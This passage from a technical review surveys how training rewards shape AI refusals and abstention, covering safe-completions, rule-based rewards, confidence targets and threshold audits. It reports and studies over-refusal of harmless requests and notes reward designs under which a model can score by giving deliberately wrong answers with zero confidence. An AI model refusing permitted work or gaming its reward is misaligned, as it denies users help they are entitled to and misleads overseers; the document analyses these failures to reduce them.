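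Separating the rewards changed more than the amount of noise in the updates. Reasoning affects the answer, but the separate scheme doesn't penalise reasoning for leading to an unsafe answer. An unbiased version would give reasoning tokens both rewards and answer tokens only the answer reward. GRPO also normalised the two rewards separately, which gives them equal influence, whereas in a sum the reward that varies more has more influence. The separate scheme also updated only on outputs with a nonzero answer advantage, and the paper doesn't state whether the 0.910 model used the same filter.

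The gap of 0.02 is small, and each score comes from a single model made by averaging the weights of four training runs, so there is no variation between runs to compare the gap with. The combined score is also a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the two squared rates), which favours lopsided results. A model that went from 92% safety and 90% compliance to 98% and 88% would improve from 0.91 to 0.93 while refusing more harmless requests. Kim and Kumar also plot the two rates separately and conclude that over-refusal fell without a loss of safety.

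The experiment supports separating reasoning from answers in a small model, but its finest unit of feedback is still the whole answer, so it doesn't test whether penalising one dangerous passage is better than penalising the answer that contains it.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completions method changes what the grader assesses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with refusal training by comparing two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the neutrally worded request in full and flatly refused the more suspicious-sounding one. Its training had made its refusals depend on the user's apparent intent, even though the information carried the same risk in both cases.

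Under the new method, a grader gives each final answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

A severe violation of the safety policy sets s to zero, and a minor one gives it an intermediate value. A response can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by giving a well-reasoned refusal and offering safe alternatives. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns three kinds of response from supervised examples: a direct answer, a high-level answer that omits operational detail, and a refusal that suggests an alternative.

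OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model was meant to refuse requests for instructions for wrongdoing, while under the new one it considers whether its response would make harmful action materially easier. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods and refuse only part of the topic.

Under the reward formula, the middle option replaces some full answers as well as some refusals. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a probability p of staying within the policy, and any violation would be severe enough to reduce the reward to 0. The average reward for a full answer is then p. If the only alternative is a bare refusal worth 0.1, the model should answer in full whenever p exceeds 10%. If it can also give a safe overview worth 0.6, p must exceed 60%.

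Grading severity can have the opposite effect. A detailed answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7 receives 0.63, slightly more than the overview, but it would receive zero if any violation reduced the safety score to zero.

The reward is still a product that covers the whole answer, so a severe violation anywhere cancels the credit for everything else. This is forfeit scoring with no additional penalty. If an answer has ten equally useful passages, the tenth is worth including only if it is at least 90% likely to comply with the policy.

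### What safe-completions improved

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one trained with refusals and the other with safe-completions. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe-completions but differed from o3 in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

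In the controlled pair, safe-completions made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, while safety stayed about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for benign and dual-use ones. In the comparison of released models, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones.

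People also compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model in its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

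The models' unsafe responses were usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Higher helpfulness scores do not necessarily mean less over-refusal. On the four-point scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2 and one with useful alternatives scores 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by refusing more constructively, without answering any request it used to refuse. The large gain on malicious prompts probably came from more constructive refusals, since the model should not have answered most of those prompts.

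Benign prompts are more informative. Replacing a bare refusal with a full answer to a benign prompt raises the score from 1 to 4, so each percentage point of refusals removed adds 0.03 to the average. A small rise could reflect a few percentage points less over-refusal, better answers or more polite refusals. The biological-risk prompts included harmless lookalikes intended to measure over-refusal, but Yuan and colleagues don't report a refusal rate. They report average helpfulness, which rose by about half a point in the controlled pair.

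*ALTSTEER (2026)* adjusts a model's internal activations to make its refusals explanatory and constructive, and is designed not to change which requests the model refuses.

Safe-completions introduced a finer scale of harm, a middle option between full help and refusal, and a reward for helpfulness on safety prompts. The controlled comparison used the same underlying model for both versions, so it shows that the changes in training together made a difference. It can't show which change was responsible, because the versions differed in all three and in their supervised examples. The milder failures are consistent with a penalty that grows with severity, but a model that had simply learned to leave out operational detail would also produce them.

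### Checking many rules and giving one score

An earlier OpenAI method gives clearer evidence on harmless requests. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke their instructions into short statements that a grader model could check, such as whether a response refuses, apologises or judges the user. The total reward is

R = R_help + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

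where R_help is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness, each φ is a quantity based on the probability that some of the statements are true, and the weights w set how much each one counts. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights so that ideal responses scored above flawed ones, using about 20 quantities for each kind of request. The criteria are fine, but they add up to one score for the whole response.

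Their policy drew a line within each topic. For hate speech, for example, the model should help classify or summarise hateful material but refuse to write it. About half of the safety prompts used in reinforcement learning were requests that the model should answer, and the researchers tested such requests separately. They compared the rules with ratings from human annotators, who scored whole responses from 1 to 7. In a blind evaluation by members of the research team, the largest models performed as follows:

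| Training | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| With human safety ratings | 0% | 15.3% |
| With rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The rules removed most of the over-refusal that the human ratings produced, but they also led to some unsafe responses. The percentages correspond to 8 needless refusals and 9 unsafe responses with the rules, against 41 needless refusals and no unsafe responses with human ratings. On this mix of prompts, a developer who considered an unsafe response more than about four times as bad as a needless refusal would prefer the model trained on human ratings. Part of the difference could therefore be that the model trained with rules is less cautious.

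The first model trained on the human data refused every harmless request in the evaluation because of a mistake in that data. Annotators had often ranked refusals highly for harmful requests, but only a third of the examples for harmless requests included a poorly ranked refusal, so the reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues added a poorly ranked refusal to every harmless example, and the new model no longer refused everything. The human ratings still covered whole responses, so adding the missing penalty for needless refusals fixed the worst of the problem without finer feedback.

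Other comparisons used smaller models. Training with the rules alone, without the helpfulness score (R_help) on safety prompts, produced slightly more over-refusal. This suggests that R_help reduced over-refusal a little, but it doesn't show what would happen with no reward for helping, because the rules themselves favoured answering harmless requests. Larger grader models also led to less over-refusal. On a set of labelled examples, average accuracy in checking the statements rose from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. Changing the ratio of harmful to harmless training prompts traded safety against over-refusal, as Elkan's theorem would suggest.

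### A separate penalty for each example

Training usually applies the same penalty weight to every example. A weight large enough to make the model refuse the most difficult harmful prompts may keep strengthening refusal on easy ones it already refuses, which can make it refuse harmless prompts too.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, give each training example its own weight. Their method requires the probability of a refusal to exceed a set level on every harmful prompt and stay below another on every harmless one. An example's weight grows while the model violates the example's requirement and shrinks once the model satisfies it by a margin. Subject to these requirements, training keeps the model close to a helpful reference model. An optional relaxation allows penalized exceptions when a requirement is too hard to meet. The method makes feedback finer across examples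 without dividing each response any further.

In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, training with separate weights made the model refuse all held-out harmful prompts and reduced its win rate on ordinary instructions by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with a requirement that held only on average, or with the other baselines, reduced the win rate by 9%. On another safety set, a classifier judged 96% of responses harmless with separate weights, compared with 71% under a fixed penalty. The model trained with separate weights also stayed closer to the reference.

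These results fit the idea that a uniform penalty pushes too hard on easy examples. Hounie and colleagues tested harmless requests, but their main results cover only ordinary instructions, not prompts that merely look harmful. Bianchi and colleagues' model held steady on general tests yet refused more than half of such prompts, so the smaller loss of quality is only indirect evidence of less over-refusal.

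### Extra penalties for suspicious tokens

In *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026), finer feedback reaches individual words. The method keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a penalty on tokens in the rejected response that have high "risk scores". For the token at position t, the score starts from

s_t = log π(y_t) − log π_ref(y_t),

the change in the token's log-probability since the start of training, given the same preceding text. A further function turns these changes into scores that are never negative. The method then selects tokens whose scores stand out from the median for that response, and gradually strengthens the extra penalty as training proceeds.

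This score picks out words in rejected responses to which the model now assigns a higher probability than its starting version did. It doesn't measure whether a word is harmful, whereas the grader in *BALTO* marks words that make a claim false. Suppose a rejected answer about cleaning products contains a dangerous instruction and some sound advice on ventilation. Both may receive the extra penalty if training on other examples has made both more likely, and the method may miss the dangerous instruction if neither has become more likely. The ordinary DPO penalty still applies to both.

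Ji and Wan report that a safety classifier passed 86.8% of responses after this training, compared with 76.2% after DPO. In a separate test on a safety data set, removing the token scores lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 66.5%, close to the 64.8% for DPO, so most of the accuracy gain over DPO depended on the token scores. Conversation quality also improved on general benchmarks. However, refusals can pass a safety classifier, and they did not test harmless requests that look harmful, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown.

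### What people think of partial answers

Whether a middle option is worth rewarding depends partly on whether people want it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate 3,840 chatbot responses in total. Each participant read a request and imagined having a benign or malicious motive for making it. The response refused flatly, refused with an explanation, redirected the user, complied partly or complied in full.

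Compared with full compliance, partial compliance reduced positive perceptions by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. It scored better than the other kinds of refusal on measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Participants still preferred full compliance, even when playing someone with a malicious motive, so these ratings can't determine where the refusal threshold should be.

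The partial answers in this study were also designed to give general information without saying that they were withholding anything, whereas a safe-completion may openly decline the dangerous part and explain why. The participants were all in the United States, read prepared responses and may not have kept to their assigned motives. The results show that people dislike flat refusals more than limited answers, but real users who need the missing details may react differently.

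Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models seldom used partial compliance, and that six reward models often ranked it below other kinds of refusal. Training against such a reward model would discourage partial answers, whether it scored whole responses or smaller parts. If an overview scores 0.2 and a flat refusal scores 0.4, a model that can't safely answer in full gets a higher reward for refusing flatly, even though people would prefer the overview.

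### Separating finer feedback from the reward for helping

Most of these improvements could have causes other than granularity. Safe-completion training rewards useful alternatives, the rule-based rewards penalise needless refusal, and the method with separate weights also limits refusals of harmless prompts. Each of these raises D, the penalty for a needless refusal, and so reduces refusals at any granularity. The fall in over-refusal after OpenAI corrected its human ratings shows how large this effect can be.

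The objection mostly doesn't apply to Kim and Kumar's final comparison, because both models received the same reward for helping on harmless prompts. The comparison provides some evidence that the unit of credit matters, but it covers only the split between reasoning and answer.

A controlled experiment would independently vary the unit of credit and the reward for helping. A grader could mark every passage of each answer for harm and usefulness. One training scheme would apply the sum of these marks to every token. The other would give each token only the marks for its own passage and later ones. Including the later marks keeps this finer scheme unbiased. An answer's total score would be the same under both schemes. Researchers would run each scheme with and without a reward for useful passages on the safety prompts, using the same starting model, prompts, penalties, KL anchor and stopping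 rule.

A second pair of runs could test the unit of scoring. One run would reward the model with the sum of the passage marks, and the other with a single verdict on the whole answer. The two methods would need to give matching scores to a completely safe answer, to a completely harmful one and to a refusal. Before either run, the model would also need supervised examples of partial answers, so that it produces some for the reward to reinforce.

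If finer credit reduces over-refusal, a model trained with it should refuse fewer harmless requests than one trained with coarser credit, provided both receive the reward for helping and refuse equally many harmful requests. If the reduction comes mainly from the reward for helping, that reward should reduce over-refusal by about the same amount under both schemes, and finer credit should add little. The test would need harmful and harmless prompts that closely resemble each other, and several training runs per scheme to show whether any difference exceeds the ordinary variation between runs.

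## How should an abstention threshold be set?

Setting a threshold starts with judging how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a health service runs an assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines. A correct answer scores 1, and "I don't know, please ask a pharmacist" scores 0. To find the error penalty λ, the service can ask its clinicians how many needless referrals to a pharmacist would be as bad as one wrong answer. If they say three for questions about side effects and 19 for questions about children's doses, Chow's rule gives thresholds of 75% and 95%.

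Some questions also carry a risk of harm. Most people who ask how much of a painkiller is dangerous are worried parents or patients who took a dose twice, but a few may intend to hurt someone. If the clinicians think that helping one person who does is as bad as withholding a correct answer from 99 others, the assistant should refuse when the probability of harm exceeds 1%.

The two thresholds interact, because a doubtful answer is worth less and so justifies less risk. If an answer is right with probability p, its average score on a harmless request is m = (1 + λ)p − λ. Let q be the probability that the request is harmful and C the cost of helping with it. Answering then scores (1 − q)m − qC on average, so the assistant should refuse when

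q > m / (m + C).

With λ = 19 and C = 99, an answer that is certain to be right has m = 1 and a limit of 1%. At 97% certainty, m is 0.4 and the limit falls to 0.4%. A system that checked accuracy and harm separately would let through an answer with p = 97% and q = 0.8%, and would lose an average of about 0.4 points on each such answer.

### What counts as one answer

A reply about a child's dose might state the amount, the interval between doses and the daily maximum. An error in any of these can hurt the child even if the others are right, so the service should score the reply as one item. If the model is 98% sure of each claim and errors are independent, the whole reply is 94% likely to be right. If the threshold for answering is between those two figures, the assistant should send the parent to a pharmacist, but scoring each claim separately would let the reply through.

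If one entry in a list of side effects is wrong, the others are still useful, so the 75% threshold can apply to each entry separately. Separate scoring also suits the question about dangerous amounts, because the assistant can leave out the amount and still tell the user whom to call after an overdose.

A model can abstain on part of a reply without deleting it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that replacing a doubtful step in a solution with "I don't know" often made the text incoherent. Their claim-level method therefore keeps the full response and highlights the claims that fall below the threshold. This would work for a list of side effects, but a parent would still see a highlighted dose, so the service would have to count it as an answer.

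### Charging for needless abstention

If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0, a model that abstains needlessly already misses the point it could have earned, so a further penalty would count that loss twice. A separate penalty makes sense when the training data also reward abstaining, as they must if some questions have no answer. For example, "How much should I give my daughter?" has no answer until the parent states her weight.

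*Abstain-R1* trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of complete and incomplete questions and compared three penalties for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question.

| Charge | Answerable: said "I don't know" | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 48.8 | 9.4 |
| 0 | 36.2 | 46.1 | 82.4 |
| 0.5 | 22.8 | 57.1 | 63.9 |
| 1 | 20.4 | 57.2 | 68.1 |

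Suppose a model gets half of the answerable questions right and always earns the full reward for abstaining on an unanswerable one. It should attempt an answer once the chance that the question is answerable exceeds 67% with no penalty for needless abstention, 50% with a penalty of 0.5 and 40% with a penalty of 1. Needless abstention did fall as the penalty rose. But raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 also increased abstention on unanswerable questions, which a lower threshold alone can't do. Either the model became better at telling the two kinds of question apart or the difference is ordinary variation between runs. The penalty also can't replace the unanswerable examples, without which the model abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable questions.

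Another approach varies the reward for abstaining with the model's ability. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models that search Wikipedia before they answer. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so a fixed reward for abstaining equals the threshold. When they trained a model without first fine-tuning it on example searches, it abstained on 99.9% of questions with an abstention reward of 0.05. With a reward of zero, the same model got 49% right.

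Their method, AWA-RL, estimates the model's success rate p on each training question, then sets the reward for abstaining to 1 − p^γ. The exponent γ, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A correction lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than the estimates imply, and raises it when the model abstains less often.

When training started from a fine-tuned model, the model abstained on 19% of questions at γ = 0.2. Compared with γ = 0, the share of its answers that were right rose from 56% to 66%, while the share of all questions it got right fell only from 55% to 53%. Without the initial fine-tuning, the model abstained on 36% of questions at γ = 1. The share of its answers that were right fell from 50% at γ = 0 to 47.5%, so it lost answering ability as well as coverage.

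The courage factor is largely another way to set a threshold. Leaving aside the correction, answering is better than abstaining when p exceeds 1 − p^γ, so the threshold is 50% for γ = 1, 38% for γ = 0.5 and about 25% for γ = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2 because it gave the best balance of accuracy and reliability on their combined measure. A 25% threshold implies that the penalty for a wrong answer is a third of the reward for a right one, a ratio a clinician would not accept for a child's dose. Designers who tune such a factor should work out what ratio it implies.

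### Stating the target in the prompt

These methods fix one policy in training, but the medical assistant needs 75% certainty for some questions and 95% for others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed stating the threshold in the prompt as an explicit confidence target. The model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A target of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints it as 2).

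Kalai and colleagues proposed that benchmarks state the confidence level above which a model should answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, which makes guessing worthwhile. A stated target allows objective grading even if the number is arbitrary, and one model can then be the best at every target. If the penalty for wrong answers is unstated, which model scores best depends on its size, with higher penalties favoring models that abstain more.

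Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to follow such targets. They drew a random target t for each training question, put it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty with GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to abstain, but about equally often whatever the target. It abstained too much even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1. They attributed this to noise from training on many targets at once. Mohamadi and colleagues had also argued that one model lacks the capacity to serve every risk preference.

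He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the training method. GRPO's normalisation cancels out the size of the penalty in any group with only two different rewards, and groups with all three outcomes (correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions) were rare and became rarer. A group of wrong answers and abstentions therefore produced the same update at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. Removing the normalisation restores the difference, but a few questions with high targets can then dominate each update, because the penalty is 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99.

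Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, and multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b:

- (1 − t)^b for a right answer,
- −t(1 − t)^(b − 1) for a wrong answer,
- 0 for abstaining.

At t = 0.9 and b = 0, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets −9. At b = 1, the rewards are 0.1 and −0.9. Because b scales both rewards equally, it doesn't affect the threshold. During training, b rises steadily from 0 to 1, which gives a strong signal early and smaller, more stable updates later.

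He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions with targets from 0 to 0.9. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Restoring the normalisation made the abstention rates for different targets nearly identical again, which is good evidence for their explanation.

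An accuracy of 68% is consistent with a target of 0.1, because the target is the minimum confidence for answering and most answers exceed it. But 81% is too low for a target of 0.9. If every answer were at least 90% likely to be right, average accuracy would be at least 90%, so the model must have answered many questions it should have skipped.

The model missed its accuracy targets mostly on questions that test factual memory. Its accuracy fell short by an average of 38 percentage points across ten targets on SimpleQA-Verified and 26 on AA-Omniscience, but it met every target on two of the three mathematics sets. When He and colleagues applied the stated penalties, the model scored below zero on both factual sets, so it would have done better by never answering. A medical assistant that relied on memory would face questions more like the factual ones than like school mathematics.

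Control was much finer on competition mathematics. Abstention rose steadily as the target increased in steps of 0.01, and accuracy generally met the target, even when it was as high as 0.95, which is beyond the range used in training.

### Reporting confidence and applying the threshold later

A model can instead answer every question during training and report how confident it is. The system then shows the answer only if the reported confidence c clears the threshold for that kind of question. Che and colleagues recommend the reward

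r = αY + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade predictions. If the answer is right with probability q, the average reward changes with c at the rate 2(q − c), so the best report is c = q. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

The correctness term is necessary because a model can also earn a good calibration score by being reliably wrong. A model with accuracy q that reports its confidence honestly earns an average reward of αq + 1 − q(1 − q). If α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time scores 0.79, while one that gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 1. The reward rises with accuracy at the rate α − 1 + 2q, which is positive for every q only when α exceeds 1. At α = 1, the rate is zero when q is zero, so the reward provides no initial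 incentive for a model that is never right to improve.

RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses α = 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a more accurate model still scores higher under this weighting. On four data sets, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with this weighting was within about two points of the accuracy from training on correctness alone.

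Doubling the weight on calibration, equivalent to α = 0.5, reduced accuracy on two of the four datasets. Accuracy fell to almost zero on DeepMath-103K, and from 21% to 10% on the hard questions in a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed. On the easy questions in that version, it fell from 63% to 53%, a much smaller proportional loss. The formula predicts this, because at α = 0.5 a model with less than a 50% chance of being right does better by giving up and reporting zero confidence. The other two datasets showed almost no loss, so a designer who tested only on similar data could miss the flaw.

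Training with the RLCR reward, which includes the Brier score, prepares a model for every abstention threshold equally. Suppose every threshold t between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the system shows its answer whenever its confidence c is at least t. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so answering and abstaining have the same expected score when the chance of being right is t. Wu and colleagues show that averaging the score over all thresholds gives the RLCR reward, Y − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

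A designer who expects mainly strict thresholds can give them more weight. Tan and colleagues built a series of rewards that differ in whether they penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more, but are all still proper. The models trained on them generally leaned in the expected direction. For doses, a reward that penalises overconfidence more would be safer.

Che and colleagues tested their reward with α = 2 on the mixture of questions that had made their models abstain on everything. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage of the easier questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% in three runs. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The small model still abstained on about a fifth of the easier questions, on which it was right more than 90% of the time. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model reached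 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an average squared error of 0.05.

These runs show that a confidence report can avoid the collapse, but a simple linear classifier read that confidence from the models' internal activations. RLCR instead has the model write its confidence as a number, and the RLCR model that He and colleagues evaluated used only multiples of 0.1. With reports that coarse, a 95% threshold for the medical assistant would accept only answers with a reported confidence of 1.0.

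The comparison of RLCR and RLEC weights the eight benchmarks equally and uses two measures, each averaged over ten accuracy targets. The shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the target t, in percentage points. The score is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

| Model and method | Average shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, RLCR | 15.6 | 0.173 |
| 4 billion, RLEC | 11.4 | 0.153 |
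| 30 billion, RLCR | 9.2 | 0.146 |
| 30 billion, RLEC | 8.3 | 0.188 |

The smaller RLEC model stayed closer to its targets than RLCR but scored lower, while the larger one did better on both measures. Almost all of the larger model's score advantage came from SimpleQA-Verified and AA-Omniscience, where RLCR gave many confident wrong answers. He and colleagues found similar error rates when they compared the larger models at equal coverage. RLEC could reach lower coverage, which matters for strict thresholds. RLCR lets the operator see a confidence for each answer and change the threshold without asking the question again.

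### Control without training the model to abstain

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* presents TAPS, a method that trains a model only to answer correctly, then uses a separate estimator to decide which answers to withhold, so none of the training rewards abstention. The most reliable estimator was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations with answers labelled right or wrong.

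At equal coverage, one system can make fewer errors than another by answering better or by withholding more of its wrong answers. The paper compares the *TruthRL* method with its starting model plus an estimator that checks whether several sampled answers agree in meaning. The starting model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL skipped and 84.6% of those that the estimator skipped. TruthRL's lower error rate therefore came from better answers, which suggests that ordinary accuracy training could supply the same benefit.

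TAPS with the probe had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL on average, and won 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where it averaged five points, and TAPS was slightly worse on the other two models. Accuracy training weakened some of the models' signs of uncertainty, so an operator has to refit the probe whenever the model changes. The method works best on a model that always answers, because an outside filter can withhold answers but can't recover ones the model didn't give.

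Refusals of harmful requests can have an adjustable threshold too. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put one special token before every refusal in the training data and another before every ordinary answer. The trained model assigns the refusal token a probability at the start of each response, and it must refuse if that probability exceeds a threshold set by the operator. Changing the threshold changed the rates of both justified and needless refusals without retraining.

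If each kind of refusal has its own token, the operator can adjust each kind separately. The medical assistant could be strict about unsafe requests and more relaxed about incomplete questions. However, a token's probability reflects how often similar training prompts came with refusals, which may differ from the probability of harm, so a 1% cut-off on the token doesn't implement a 1% limit on harm until someone has checked the two against each other. The method also depends on harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, and including them gave a better trade-off between the two kinds of refusal.

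Operators who can't train a model or see its probabilities can adjust its abstention threshold only through the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models to state their confidence, told them the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and added principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With GPT-5 mini on PopQA, removing the payoffs raised coverage from 56% to 76% and the error rate among answered questions from 36% to 43%. Removing the request for confidence cut coverage to 25%.

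The stated payoffs influenced the model but did not set its threshold. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, Chow's rule gives a threshold of 70%. Raising the penalty to 100 moves the threshold to 99.4%, yet the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a large effect, but the model should then have abstained every time, and it still gave two thirds of the correct answers it knew. For GPT-5 mini, a simple cut-off on stated confidence produced fewer errors than I-CALM at the same coverage (32% against 36%), though I-CALM did better on the two other models.

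### One threshold or several

Kalai and colleagues write that an ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That is a serious difficulty for a public benchmark, but a health service knows more about its application and can at least set different penalties for broad topics.

Suppose the assistant is 85% sure of each answer. Answering gains 0.4 points on average if the question is about side effects and loses 2 if it is about a dose. When one question in ten is about a dose and the rest are about side effects, a single threshold of 75% averages +0.16 points per question, and a single threshold of 95% averages 0. Using 75% for side effects and 95% for doses averages +0.36.

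Separate thresholds require sorting questions by topic, which will sometimes produce mistakes. When the topic is uncertain and the assistant is 85% confident in its answer, it should, by the same figures, apply the stricter threshold once the chance that the question concerns a dose exceeds one in six.

A single threshold can affect people differently. Zhang and colleagues warn that models tend to know less about minority cultures and topics in less common languages, so their method may lead to more abstentions on those questions. Any threshold based on the chance of being right has this effect. People who don't get an answer may also have fewer alternatives. If a correct answer about a dose is worth twice as much to someone with no pharmacist nearby, the threshold for that person falls from 95% to about 90%. Zong and colleagues make a similar point about legal advice. A friend who recently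 filed the same kind of case might reasonably tell you the deadline if it is close and you can't afford a lawyer.

### Users and third parties

When the user also bears the consequences of a mistake, there is a good case for letting them choose the confidence target. A nurse who will check a dose against a reference book may want an answer at 75% confidence, while a parent in the middle of the night may be unable to check it and want a higher target. A service can offer this choice through an explicit confidence target or an adjustable cut-off, and can still set a minimum.

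Harm to other people is different because they take no part in the conversation, and a user who planned to poison someone would give that harm zero weight. The service should therefore choose the weight itself and apply the threshold where the user's prompt can't change it. Users' ratings are a poor basis for choosing it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people preferred full answers even when they played someone with a malicious motive, so a reward based only on such ratings would leave out the harm to the victim.

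A refusal can also harm third parties. When a child has just swallowed some tablets and a parent asks how many are dangerous, a needless refusal harms the child. If the clinicians decide that refusing in such an emergency is as bad as ten ordinary refusals, the limit on the probability of harm rises from 1% to about 9%.

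## How can the threshold of a trained model be measured?

A model trained for a 75% threshold may end up with a different one. An auditor can use the model's behaviour alone to find where it switches between answering and abstaining, without knowing which penalties its developers used. For each question, the auditor measures how often the model is right when it has to answer, and whether it answers when it is allowed to abstain.

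### From answers to an implied penalty

The auditor first removes the option to abstain and asks each question many times, in a new conversation each time. The share of correct answers estimates p, the chance that the model's answer is correct. The auditor then restores the option to abstain, asks the questions again and plots the share of questions the model answers against p. The model's threshold, t, is the value of p at which the curve crosses 50%. If abstaining scores zero, the implied error penalty is t/(1 − t).

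Suppose an audit of 1,000 questions gives these results:

| Right when forced to answer | Questions | Answered when free to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 15% |
| 60% | 200 | 28% |
| 70% | 200 | 45% |
| 80% | 200 | 65% |
| 90% | 200 | 80% |

A logistic curve fitted to these figures crosses 50% at t = 72%, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 74%. The implied penalty is 2.6, with an interval from 2.4 to 2.9. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, the interval for the penalty would run from 2.0 to 3.5. High penalties are harder to estimate precisely, because a threshold between 93% and 97% corresponds to a penalty from 13 to 32.

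Even with 20 attempts per question, the estimate of p has a standard error of about ten percentage points when p is 70%, so some questions land in the top group by luck. The auditor can correct for this by using half the attempts to group the questions and the other half to estimate each group's success rate.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It measured confidence by the probability the model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set, rather than by repeating each question. GPT-4o got 64% of the questions right when it had to answer, and abstained on 57% when it was allowed to. Its threshold was about 77%, which implies a penalty of 3.3. The switch from abstaining to answering was gradual. By the fitted slope,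 GPT-4o would answer about a quarter of questions at 57% confidence and abstain on about a quarter at 97%. An audit should therefore report the slope as well as the threshold.

The 77% also depends on the prompt, which warned GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct answer and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model to answer only above a stated confidence. Their fitted formula implies that a stated threshold of 50% produced an actual threshold of about 82%. Google's Gemma 3 27B rarely abstained when given the same instruction until they reworded it.

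Inferring a penalty from the measured threshold also assumes that the model's confidence estimates are accurate. If a model answers whenever it is at least 90% confident, but is right only 70% of the time at that level, the audit will find a threshold of 70%. That figure correctly describes the risk to users, but it doesn't show that training taught the model a penalty of 2.3, because an overconfident model would behave the same way under a penalty of 9.

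### Why an abstention rate can't identify a threshold

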